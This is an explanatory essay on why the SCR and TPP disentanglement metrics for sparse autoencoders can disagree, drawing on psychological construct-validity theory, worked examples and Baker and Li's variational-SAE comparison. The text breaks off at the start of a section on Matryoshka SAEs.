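# When interpretability metrics for the same property disagree

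## What the metrics claim to measure, and how a measurement is validated

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes internally. Researchers score their methods with metrics, and two metrics for the same property sometimes disagree. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) compared a pair of sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, on two standard measures of how cleanly such a tool separates concepts. The newer design beat its size-matched baseline on one measure and lost on the other.

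Understanding a disagreement like this requires some terms from interpretability and from psychology, where researchers had the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s.

### Activations, sparse autoencoders, probes and ablation

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment in the text. Researchers want to identify concepts from these numbers, but a single number seldom represents a single concept, because it often varies with several unrelated ones.

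One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a labelled concept from activations, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer. They also caution against concluding too much from the presence of information, since a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

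A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form, where x is the activation:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which computes one number for each unit of the dictionary and uses ReLU to turn negative numbers into zero. These units are called latents, and a latent fires when its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction and adds up the results. Training reduces both the reconstruction error (the first term of the loss) and the total activity of the latents (the second term), which is weighted by λ. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

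Suppose, for example, that each activation vector has only two numbers, and "She works as a nurse" produces x = (3, 2). An SAE has three latents, which a researcher has named after the texts that make them fire: nurse, with direction (1, 0); woman, with direction (0, 1); and professor, with direction (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with biases of −0.2, −0.1 and 0. The nurse latent comes to 2.8 and the woman latent to 1.9. The professor latent comes to −0.2 before ReLU, which sets it to zero. The decoder returns (2.8, 1.9), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 and the penalty on latent activity is 4.7λ.

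Ablation means replacing part of a model's activations with zero, an average or values from another input, to see what changes. Zeroing the woman latent turns the reconstruction into (2.8, 0). One probe predicts "nurse" when the first number is above 1, and another predicts "woman" when the second number is above 1. Both predictions are positive before the ablation, and only the "nurse" prediction stays positive afterwards. Separate, small sets of latents carry the two concepts, a property called disentanglement.

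A second SAE has a single "female nurse" latent pointing along (0.83, 0.55). On this sentence the latent fires at about 3.6, which reproduces (3, 2) up to rounding and incurs a sparsity penalty of 3.6λ. This SAE does better than the first on both terms of the loss, but ablating its one latent removes both concepts. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE that fires a single latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing anything about the model. A good training loss therefore does not guarantee disentanglement, so researchers need another way to measure it.

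### How SAEBench sorts its metrics

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so an SAE's latents can't be compared with them directly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that researchers rely on proxy metrics instead, and choose which SAE designs to build on based on small differences in those metrics. SAEBench is the standard collection of these proxies. Karvonen and colleagues released it with more than 200 trained SAEs and grouped its metrics under four headings.

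| Heading | Intended property | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Single latents match meaningful concepts | Sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Interpretability | People can understand what a latent stands for | Autointerp score |
| Reconstruction | The SAE's output preserves the model's behaviour | Loss recovered |
| Feature disentanglement | Separate concepts sit in separate latents | Unlearning, SCR, TPP |

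Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe limited to k latents. Feature absorption is a defect in which, for example, a latent for "starts with S" fires on most such words but skips a few because a more specific latent fires on them instead. For the autointerp score, a language model describes a latent and then predicts from that description which texts make the latent fire. Loss recovered compares the model's next-word predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations to its predictions when the activations are zeroed. The unlearning test suppresses latents tied to hazardous biology and checks whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.

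The other two disentanglement metrics are the ones that disagree in Baker and Li's comparison. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a biased probe, such as gender from a probe meant to detect profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures how much ablating one concept's latents harms that concept's probe but not the probes for other concepts.

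SAEBench presents both SCR and TPP as tests of completeness, meaning that a small set of latents captures the whole concept, and isolation, meaning that different concepts use different latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* introduced TPP alongside the family of tests that SCR belongs to, and its abstract uses the verb "disentangle" for both. A reader who accepts that the two scores measure the same property will expect them to rank SAEs in roughly the same order.

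The sorting is loose, though. SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention on latents can change one fact (the country Paris is in) without changing a related one (the language people speak there). Karvonen and colleagues call RAVEL a disentanglement metric when they discuss results, but they omit it from their list of headings.

### Constructs and the relations around them

Psychologists call a property like disentanglement a construct, meaning that a metric is meant to measure it but nobody can observe it directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct in psychology as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that was trying to settle what evidence a test needs before publication. Some tests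 were easy to check, since an employer who wants to predict job performance can correlate test scores with job performance. Tests of traits such as anxiety were harder to check because no independent measure of the trait was good enough to compare the scores against.

Their example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, and that average scores fall in the expected order across four diagnosed groups. X also has almost no relation to social class or vocational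 aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result is decisive, so the case for X depends on how well the results as a whole fit what people already believe about anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations a nomological network, and at least some of these relations must involve observables. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. It applies to an interpretation of the score, so evidence may support one interpretation but not another.

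Interpretability has the beginnings of such a network. Chanin expects a good SAE metric to track true quality where it is known, rise as training proceeds, give the same score under a new random seed, separate different SAEs by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way when supposedly interchangeable settings change. Experiments can check each of these relations without observing disentanglement directly.

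If two tests of one construct do not correlate as expected, Cronbach and Meehl write, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test or the formulation of the construct. Deciding between these usually takes other evidence. In their example, people first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch. It then turned out to be more regular than touch and to fit better with the rest of physics, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

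*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the rival accounts that philosophers have since proposed. The most demanding, Denny Borsboom's, requires that the construct really exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for capabilities such as reasoning in language models. The requirement is easier to meet for SAEs trained on artificial data, where the experimenter built in the true features. For SAEs trained on a real model, researchers have to rely mostly on the network of expected relations.

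### Agreement that comes from the method

Agreement between metrics can also mislead. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every score reflects both the property being measured and the procedure used to measure it. They therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property, preferably ones that work very differently. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with measures of different properties. To test for both, a researcher must measure at least two properties with at least two methods.

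Here is a small invented example. Imagine a few hundred SAEs, each scored for disentanglement and for concept detection, once with probes and once by a language model acting as judge. Suppose that 20% of the variation in every score comes from the property, 70% from quirks of the method and 10% from noise, and that the two properties are unrelated, as are the two methods. The correlations follow directly:

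| | Disentanglement, probes | Detection, probes | Disentanglement, judge | Detection, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement, probes | (.90) | | | |
| Detection, probes | .70 | (.90) | | |
| Disentanglement, judge | .20 | .00 | (.90) | |
| Detection, judge | .00 | .20 | .70 | (.90) |

The numbers in brackets are each score's agreement with itself on a second run. Scores that share a method correlate at .70 even though they are supposed to measure unrelated things, while scores that share a property correlate at .20. A researcher who computed only the two probe-based scores would find a strong correlation and might report that the two support each other, even though the correlation comes mostly from the shared probe.

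Campbell and Fiske require measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. The invented scores pass if .20 counts as clearly above zero. Campbell and Fiske also want same-trait correlations to exceed those between different traits measured by the same method, and the invented scores fail this test badly. Real data often showed the same pattern. In a 1937 study of rats that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, hunger and thirst correlated .87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as either measure's agreement with itself. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated only .48. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same kind of check to AI benchmarks, as in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026).

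SCR and TPP both train linear probes, use them to pick latents, and set those latents to zero. Because their methods overlap this much, agreement between them would be weak evidence that either one measures disentanglement. Their disagreement is more interesting, since the shared steps should have made their results similar.

### Reliability, validity and usefulness

The bracketed numbers in the table are reliabilities, which measure how closely a metric repeats its score when applied to the same object again. Reliability limits what a validity study can show because, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) states, a measure's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. At a reliability of .40, the observed correlation can be at most about .63, even if the underlying relation is perfect.

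A reliable metric can still correlate weakly with the property it is meant to measure. The invented scores have a reliability of .90, so their correlation with the true property could be as high as .95, but it is actually the square root of .20, or about .45. Chanin similarly notes that any arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents would pass a test of repeatability.

Usefulness for a task is a separate matter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, someone who wants to remove gender information from a profession classifier can treat a high SCR score on the classifier's dataset as direct evidence of success at that task, whether or not it is evidence of disentanglement in general. A claim about disentanglement in general needs much more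 evidence than a claim about one task, and papers that introduce a new SAE design are usually meant to support the general claim.

### Four readings of a disagreement

Campbell and Fiske end their paper with three possible explanations for why two methods fail to converge: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Cronbach and Meehl add that the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction. If we also include measurement noise, two interpretability metrics can disagree for four reasons: noise, a faulty metric, two constructs that share a name, or a difference in setup.

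Noise can make metrics appear to disagree. Scores depend on random choices, such as which examples go into a probe's training set. If the gap between two SAEs' scores is smaller than the spread of repeated scores for one of them, the metrics have not really disagreed. Running each metric several times shows whether this is the case.

A metric is faulty when it responds to something other than the property it claims to measure. SCR and TPP may have this fault, according to Baker and Li, because both reward selective ablation, which is easier in an SAE where few latents ever fire. Researchers can test for this by scoring objects whose correct ranking is known beforehand, such as a trained SAE and a deliberately damaged copy. A disagreement between two metrics shows at most that one of them is faulty, and the other may be faulty too.

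Both metrics may also work but measure different constructs that share a name. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Something similar could happen with disentanglement. If the toy SAE kept its clean woman latent but merged nurse and doctor into one "hospital worker" latent, removing gender from a profession probe would work well, and SCR would correctly be high. TPP would correctly be low, because ablating the merged latent to disrupt the nurse probe would also ruin the doctor probe. Karvonen and colleagues found a hint of such a split in their results. TPP favoured SAEs with more than 400 latents active at a time, while SCR, which they call conceptually related to TPP, did not.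 Correlations with further measures can show whether a construct needs dividing.

The last possible explanation for a disagreement is a difference in setup. SAEBench computes SCR and TPP with anywhere from 5 to 500 ablated latents, so two laboratories can report the same metric after running quite different tests. The dataset, the probe and the baseline can also differ. Changing one factor at a time shows which of them matters. Baker and Li used the same checkpoints, dataset and numbers of ablated latents for both scores, which rules out the most obvious setup differences in their case.

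## How spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation are computed

SCR and TPP are both based on SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for repairing a classifier that has learned the wrong cue. In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that influence the classifier and removes those unrelated to its task.

### SHIFT and its automation

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on activations from a small language model, Pythia-70M, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession were perfectly correlated in this data, so training did not favor profession over gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female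 nurses. Its predictions matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time.

Next they identified 67 latents that mattered to the classifier's output. They looked at the texts that make each latent fire and the words it promotes, judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero. The classifier's profession accuracy rose to 88.5%, and its predictions' agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies, with the 55 latents still off, raised profession accuracy to 93.1%. A classifier trained on the balanced set reached 93.0%.

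The judging used no gender labels, so SHIFT can work even when nobody has labelled the unwanted cue. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used gender labels to pick the 55 latents that contributed most to gender accuracy, and ablating those also gave 88.5%. They called this comparison the "feature skyline", and SCR is essentially an automated version of it.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned the repair into a score for SAEs. They reasoned that the repair should work better with an SAE that keeps gender and profession in separate latents. At first they replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each latent related to each concept. Scores computed without this judge correlated strongly with scores computed with it (0.81 for the SHIFT-based score and 0.88 for TPP). They also checked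 that both scores rise on average as an SAE trains.

In the December 2024 post announcing SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge because of its cost and possible biases. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced human judgement with the feature skyline, trying from 1 to 200 latents. The standard version of SCR therefore needs the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. A high score means someone with gender labels can find the right latents, which is easier than finding them by reading.

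### SCR, step by step

For professors and nurses, the procedure is:

1. Build a biased subset containing only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced subset containing all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe on the biased subset to tell professors from nurses. It will usually learn a mixture of profession and gender.
3. Train a separate probe to predict gender, and rank the SAE's latents by their attribution to it.
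4. Zero the top N latents without retraining the biased probe.
5. Measure the biased probe's profession accuracy on the balanced subset before and after the ablation. Compare the gain with the accuracy of an "oracle" probe trained directly on profession.

The score is

SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where each A is an accuracy for profession. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain the scale: at 1 the ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the unwanted cue, and at 0 it recovers none. The score is negative if the ablation does more harm than good. Applied to the SHIFT accuracies above, the formula gives (0.885 − 0.619) / (0.930 − 0.619), or about 0.86 before retraining.

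The attribution in step 3 has a simple form because the probe is linear. Let d be a latent's decoder direction and P the probe's weights:

attribution = (d · P) × (mean activation on women − mean activation on men)

The dot product is how much the probe's output rises per unit of the latent's activity. Multiplying it by the difference in activity gives the latent's contribution to the gap between the probe's average outputs for women and men. A negative value means the latent narrows this gap.

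Take the three-latent SAE from the previous section, whose directions were (1, 0) for nurse, (0, 1) for woman and (−0.6, 0.8) for professor. Suppose that the gender probe has weights (0.1, 1), and invent some average activities:

| Latent | d · P | Women minus men | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.600 |
| Nurse | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Professor | 0.74 | −0.1 | −0.074 |

SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of their attribution, so at N = 1 it removes the woman latent and at N = 2 it also removes the professor latent. The professor latent barely distinguishes women from men, but removing it may damage the profession classifier.

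In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so the result is the original activation minus the ablated latents' contributions. In the earlier example, "She works as a nurse" had the activation (3, 2) and the woman latent fired at 1.9, so ablating that latent leaves (3, 0.1). The SAE failed to capture the remaining 0.1, and the probe can still use it.

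### A worked SCR score, and what a small denominator does

Suppose the biased probe has an accuracy of 0.70 on professions, ablation raises this to 0.78, and the oracle reaches 0.90. Then SCR = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4. If the ablated accuracy were 0.79, the score would be 0.45, so an error of 0.01 in that accuracy changes the score by 0.05.

If the oracle reaches only 0.73, an ablated accuracy of 0.712 gives the same score, 0.012 / 0.03 = 0.4. The same error of 0.01 then raises the ablated accuracy to 0.722 and the score to 0.73, a change of 0.33. SAEBench uses 1,000 test texts, so this error is ten biographies. With that many texts, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.7 is about 0.014, though some of the error cancels if every probe is tested on the same texts.

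The denominator becomes small when the biased probe relies mostly on profession. On the balanced subset, the probe's accuracies for profession and gender can add up to at most 1.5, because its answer for a male nurse or a female professor can match only one of the two labels. Pythia-70M's probe for professors and nurses matched gender 77% of the time and profession 72%. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 64% and 86%. Because Gemma's probe had little profession accuracy left to recover, Karvonen and colleagues reversed the roles in the 2024 paper, ablating profession latents to improve gender classification. The "unwanted" cue in an SCR score may therefore be profession rather than gender.

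They also chose pairs of classes for which the probe would reach at least 0.60 on both labels. Together with the limit of 1.5, this keeps the base accuracy at or below 0.90. SAEBench also averages over eight pairs, so an error of 0.33 in one pair moves the average by only about 0.04.

### TPP, step by step

SCR needs a dataset in which two labels can be made to coincide, and few datasets have suitable labels. TPP needs only one set of labels with several classes. Two classes are too few, because a probe for "professor or not" and a probe for "nurse or not" would then make the same distinction. Adding attorneys solves this. The steps are:

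1. For each profession, train a probe to separate its biographies from a mixture of the others, and record the probe's accuracy A_j.
2. For each profession, rank the latents by attribution to its probe, this time keeping the sign, and take the top N.
3. Zero one profession's latents and measure the accuracy of every probe. Restore them and repeat for the next profession.
4. Average the drops in the targeted probes, and subtract the average drop in the others.

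Gupte and colleagues write the score as

TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_ij) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_ij)

where A_ij is the accuracy of the probe for profession j after ablation of the latents for profession i. Here are some invented drops, with each probe's starting accuracy in brackets:

| Latents ablated | Professor probe (0.90) | Nurse probe (0.94) | Attorney probe (0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
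| Professor's | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Nurse's | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Attorney's | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The targeted drops on the diagonal average 0.20 and the other six average 0.03, so TPP is 0.17. TPP is a difference between accuracy drops, so it has no small denominator to magnify errors, but its scale depends on the probes. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe that has lost all its information has an accuracy of 0.50. The probes in the table start at 0.92 on average, so the highest TPP they could reasonably give is about 0.42. A TPP of 0.17 and an SCR of 0.4 are therefore on different scales, and only the two metrics' rankings of SAEs can be compared.

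The ranking in step 2 is meant to pick latents that contribute to the targeted class, but a latent that fires mostly on professors and pushes the nurse probe towards "no" also gets a positive attribution, because both factors in the formula are negative. Taken literally, the formula can select a clean professor latent as one of the nurse latents. Ablating it would then harm the professor probe and lower TPP, even though the SAE had separated the two professions correctly.

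### Completeness and isolation

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues justify zero-ablation as a strict test of completeness. They argue that pushing a few key latents to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many latents, whereas zeroing removes the concept entirely only if it covers every latent that carries the concept. This is true of the concept itself, but both scores are based on accuracy, which changes only when a probe's output crosses its decision threshold.

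A simple case shows how much this matters for SCR. Suppose that the biased probe adds 1.0 when a nurse latent fires and 1.5 when a woman latent fires. It answers "nurse" above 1.25, halfway between a male professor's total of 0 and a female nurse's total of 2.5. The table compares removing 40% of the gender signal with removing all of it:

| Biography | Before | 40% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
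| Male professor | 0, right | 0, right | 0, right |
| Female professor | 1.5, wrong | 0.9, right | 0, right |
| Male nurse | 1.0, wrong | 1.0, wrong | 1.0, wrong |
| Female nurse | 2.5, right | 1.9, right | 1.0, wrong |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With a perfect oracle, the partial removal scores 0.5 and the complete removal scores 0. Zeroing the woman latent makes the probe classify every biography as male, because its threshold was set for a mixture of men and women. The problem disappears if the SAE also has a matching man latent and SCR ablates both, because the two shifts cancel. Refitting the threshold would also fix it. SHIFT has an optional retraining step that can do this, but SCR omits it.

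Real biographies vary much more than these four, so the effect should be milder in practice. In SHIFT, ablation alone raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining added 4.6 points. A better threshold may explain part of the gain from retraining, though retraining can also repair other damage. More complete removal therefore tends to raise the SCR score, but not always.

Removing more of a concept stops raising the TPP score once the probe's accuracy falls to chance. Suppose that being a nurse adds 1.0 to the nurse probe's output and the probe's threshold is 0.5. Removing 60% of the nurse signal leaves 0.4, so the probe misses every nurse and its accuracy falls to chance. Removing the other 40% doesn't change the accuracy. An SAE that concentrates most of a concept in the top N latents can therefore score as well as one that concentrates all of it there.

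The two metrics also differ in which concepts they test for separation. SCR tests whether gender is separate from profession. If the ablated latents also carry profession, accuracy after ablation is lower, but harm to any third concept does not affect the score. TPP tests whether professions are separate from one another, and harm to gender does not affect its score.

TPP explicitly accounts for isolation by subtracting the average accuracy drop in the other classes' probes, but this average can stay low even when two classes share latents. SAEBench uses five classes from each dataset, which gives 20 combinations of one class's latents with another class's probe. If attorneys and accountants shared all their latents, and ablating either class's latents lowered the accuracy of the other's probe by 0.20, the subtracted average would rise by only 0.40 / 20 = 0.02.

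The final score also combines completeness and isolation into one number, so neither can be recovered from the score alone. A targeted drop of 0.20 with a spillover of 0.03 gives 0.17, and so does a drop of 0.35 with a spillover of 0.18. However, SAEBench's result files list the targeted drop separately. One file on Hugging Face lists a TPP of 0.093 and a targeted drop of 0.109 with two latents ablated, so the other probes lost about 0.016 on average.

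### Where published definitions differ

The TPP formula printed in Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 paper uses maxima instead of means and subtracts the original accuracy from the ablated accuracy. Every drop is then negative, so the maximum is the smallest drop. For the table of professions, the printed formula gives −0.16 − (−0.01) = −0.15. Using the largest drops, which may be what the maxima were meant to capture, would give 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18.

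The formula in the SAEBench announcement, from December of the same year, already uses means. Both the announcement and the 2025 paper keep the reversed sign, so the invented SAE would score −0.17. However, high scores are good in the accompanying text, and the score on Hugging Face is positive, so the software evidently computes drops. Gupte and colleagues' version is the one to follow.

Other choices differ too. The table compares the 2024 paper, SAEBench and the 2026 audit by Chanin.

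| Choice | 2024 paper | SAEBench | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents ablated (N) | Up to 50 in the main results | 5 to 500, with 20 featured | 2 to 500, with 10 called canonical |
| Selection for SCR | Attribution to the biased probe plus a judge, or attribution to a gender probe | Attribution to a gender probe | Difference in mean activation |
| Selection for TPP | Signed attribution | Signed attribution | Damage to the class's probe |
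| Summary for TPP | Maxima | Means | Means |

The audit probably used the same selection rule as SAEBench and only described it differently. Chanin ran SAEBench's own software and matched its published scores for one SAE to within 0.012, apart from SCR at N = 500. A real difference in rules could matter. In the three-latent example, ranking by difference in mean activation would put the nurse latent second, while ranking by attribution puts the professor latent second.

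The choice of N has a large effect. A small N may miss part of a concept, which hurts completeness, while a large N is more likely to include latents that carry something else, which hurts isolation. Chanin's average scores for a single SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, show how differently the two metrics respond:

| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.025 |
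| 20 | 0.263 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.345 |

SCR levels off at around 50 latents, but TPP is still rising at 500. With 10 latents, the targeted probes lose only slightly more accuracy than the others, so TPP gives little basis for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they raised N, the number of latents, until different SAEs got clearly different scores, and that no value is obviously right. Choosing N this way guarantees that the metric separates SAEs, but not that it ranks them correctly.

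Chanin reports that the scores also depend on two of the probe's training settings, the penalty on the size of its weights and the batch size, which SAEBench sets to 0.001 and 16 texts. These settings can change how much the biased probe relies on gender, which sets SCR's base accuracy. They can also change the weights P, which determine the latents that each metric ablates.

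## Different metrics applied to the same autoencoders

Baker and Li used both SCR and TPP to score two SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, which is the most direct way to find out whether the metrics agree. The scores conflicted, and Baker and Li then tried five ways to explain the conflict away.

### A variational SAE with few live latents

Both SAEs keep only the k largest latents for each input. For the variational one, Baker and Li add random noise to every latent's value during training, before picking the k largest. They also add a penalty to the loss:

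penalty = β × ½ Σ μᵢ²

Here μᵢ is the value of latent i before noise is added, and β is the weight of the penalty. The noise was meant to push the latents' directions apart. It blurs each latent's value, which makes latents with similar directions easy to confuse, so the SAE should reconstruct better if it separates them.

The penalty applies to every latent, including those that miss the top k and so contribute nothing to the reconstruction. As a side effect, many latents shrank until they never fired, which left the variational SAE with 1,474 live latents, far fewer than the baseline.

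In the 2025 version of the paper, Baker and Li found that the variational SAE did better than the full baseline on both SCR and TPP, and they took this as confirmation that its latents were better organised. They have since rejected that inference because both metrics reward selective ablation, which is easier when few latents are live.

Suppose a large dictionary spreads gender evenly over 40 latents and a small one spreads it evenly over 20, and neither mixes gender with anything else. Ablating 20 of these latents removes half the gender signal from the large dictionary and all of it from the small one. The small dictionary will usually get the higher SCR score, although both separate gender from profession perfectly.

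Real SAEs show a similar pattern. Chanin scored two SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000. With 50 latents ablated, the smaller SAE did better on both SCR (0.410 against 0.349) and TPP (0.138 against 0.094). Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that SCR falls for most SAE designs as the dictionary grows. They first suspected that this was because a fixed number of ablated latents is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but SCR still fell when they varied that number. They suspect instead that larger dictionaries split concepts into finer pieces. Whatever the cause, comparing dictionaries of different sizes can't isolate the effect of a new training method.

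Baker and Li therefore masked the baseline by keeping its N most frequently used latents and switching off the rest, then scored what was left. They repeated this for many values of N to get a curve to compare the variational SAE against. They also scored 90 random subsets of the baseline's latents. If the variational SAE scores above the curve at N = 1,474, its small dictionary can't fully explain its advantage. A score below the curve would mean that an ordinary SAE cut to the same size does better.

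| Metric | Variational SAE | Baseline masked to 1,474 latents | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 | +0.082 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 | −0.085 |

On SCR, the variational SAE ranked above the masked baseline at every size and above all the random subsets. But it ranked below both the most-used latents and the random subsets on TPP at 1,474. Baker and Li point out that reporting only SCR or only TPP would have led to confident but opposite claims.

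### Five attempts to explain the conflict

The scores in the table are averages over runs with 2, 5, 10 and 20 latents ablated, so one unusual run could have caused the disagreement between SCR and TPP. Baker and Li looked at the four runs separately. In all four, the variational SAE scored better on SCR and the baseline scored better on TPP, which rules out an artefact of averaging. The four runs are not independent evidence, though, because the two latents ablated in the smallest run are also ablated in the other three.

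The conflict might also have depended on the choice of test biographies. To check, Baker and Li drew 200 bootstrap samples from the test set and recomputed both margins on each. The 95% interval ran from +0.024 to +0.150 for the SCR margin and from −0.090 to −0.081 for the TPP margin. Neither includes zero, so the conflict does not depend on a few odd biographies. When they also resampled the training texts and selected the latents afresh, the SCR interval widened to between +0.008 and +0.171, which still excludes zero.

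The SCR interval is about fifteen times as wide as the TPP interval, which is consistent with SCR dividing by an accuracy gap that can be small. For individual runs, the SCR interval excludes zero only when two latents are ablated. The evidence that the baseline does better on TPP is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the variational SAE does better on SCR.

Baker and Li's third idea concerned masking by frequency, which removes the baseline's rarest latents. If SCR depended mostly on rare latents and TPP on common ones, masking would have lowered the baseline's SCR score without affecting its TPP score. They predicted this difference between the metrics but did not find it. The latents with the largest effects on either metric lay between the 55th and 73rd percentiles of usage, however many were ablated. The two metrics may still depend on different latents, since SCR is based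 on gender and TPP on professions, but those latents don't differ much in how often they fire.

The conflict between SCR and TPP also appears outside professors and nurses, the pair used for the original SCR score, but it is clearer for biographies than for Amazon reviews. Baker and Li added three more pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. SCR scores were higher for the variational SAE on seven of the eight pairs. TPP, which gives one score per dataset, was higher for the baseline's most-used latents on both datasets. When the variational SAE was compared with random subsets of the baseline's latents instead, the TPP result on Amazon reviews was about even.

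Finally, the masked baseline might have been an unfair comparison. It was trained with its full dictionary and then had most of it masked, whereas an SAE trained with only 1,474 latents could arrange them better. Baker and Li trained such an SAE. On professors and nurses, its SCR score was within 0.0000001 of the masked baseline's, and its TPP score was slightly higher (0.203 against 0.191).

The near-perfect SCR match did not carry over to the other data. Replacing the masked baseline with the newly trained one changed the baseline's SCR score by an average of 0.075 across the eight pairs, which is about the size of the disputed margin, and by as much as 0.138. These shifts mostly cancelled out, so the average margin barely changed (+0.072 with the masked baseline and +0.079 with the new one), and six of the eight pairs still favoured the variational SAE. The average result looks robust,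 but relying on a single pair could easily have been misleading.

### What the conflict leaves open

These checks make the disagreement between SCR and TPP hard to dismiss, but they do not show which metric is right. They compare scores only with other scores, and nobody knows which of the two SAEs separates concepts better. A far larger study of the same kind would have the same limitation, even if it found that the metrics conflict on thousands of SAEs.

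The checks also don't rule out that both metrics accurately measure different things, as they would for the toy SAE that had a clean "woman" latent but merged nurses and doctors.

The TPP score depends on how much ablation damages the targeted probes and how much it damages the others. In the 2025 comparison with the full baseline, ablation in the baseline did more of both kinds of damage, so the variational SAE had less spillover but also a weaker intended effect. Reporting both parts of the score for the comparison with the masked baseline would show whether the variational SAE loses on completeness or on isolation.

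Baker and Li compared one pair of checkpoints and ran the diagnostics on a single seed, so another training run could give different margins. Resampling the test texts does not measure this variation. Baker and Li also trained one of the SAEs with an auxiliary loss, an additional training objective, and the other without it, so any real difference between the two may come from that loss rather than the variational method. This difference in training weakens conclusions about variational SAEs more than conclusions about the metrics, because the metrics were applied to the same two SAEs.

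Pythia-70M's very small size is a further concern. Karvonen and colleagues found that metrics based on labelled concepts behaved differently on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, which they attribute to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions and demographics. If they are right, Pythia-70M is poorly suited to testing how cleanly an SAE separates such concepts, and the conflict might look different in a larger model.

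### Designs that trail on reconstruction and lead on disentanglement

In SAEBench, a much broader comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and from about 20 to 1,000 latents active at a time. The most striking results came from Matryoshka SAEs, which work quite differently from the other designs.

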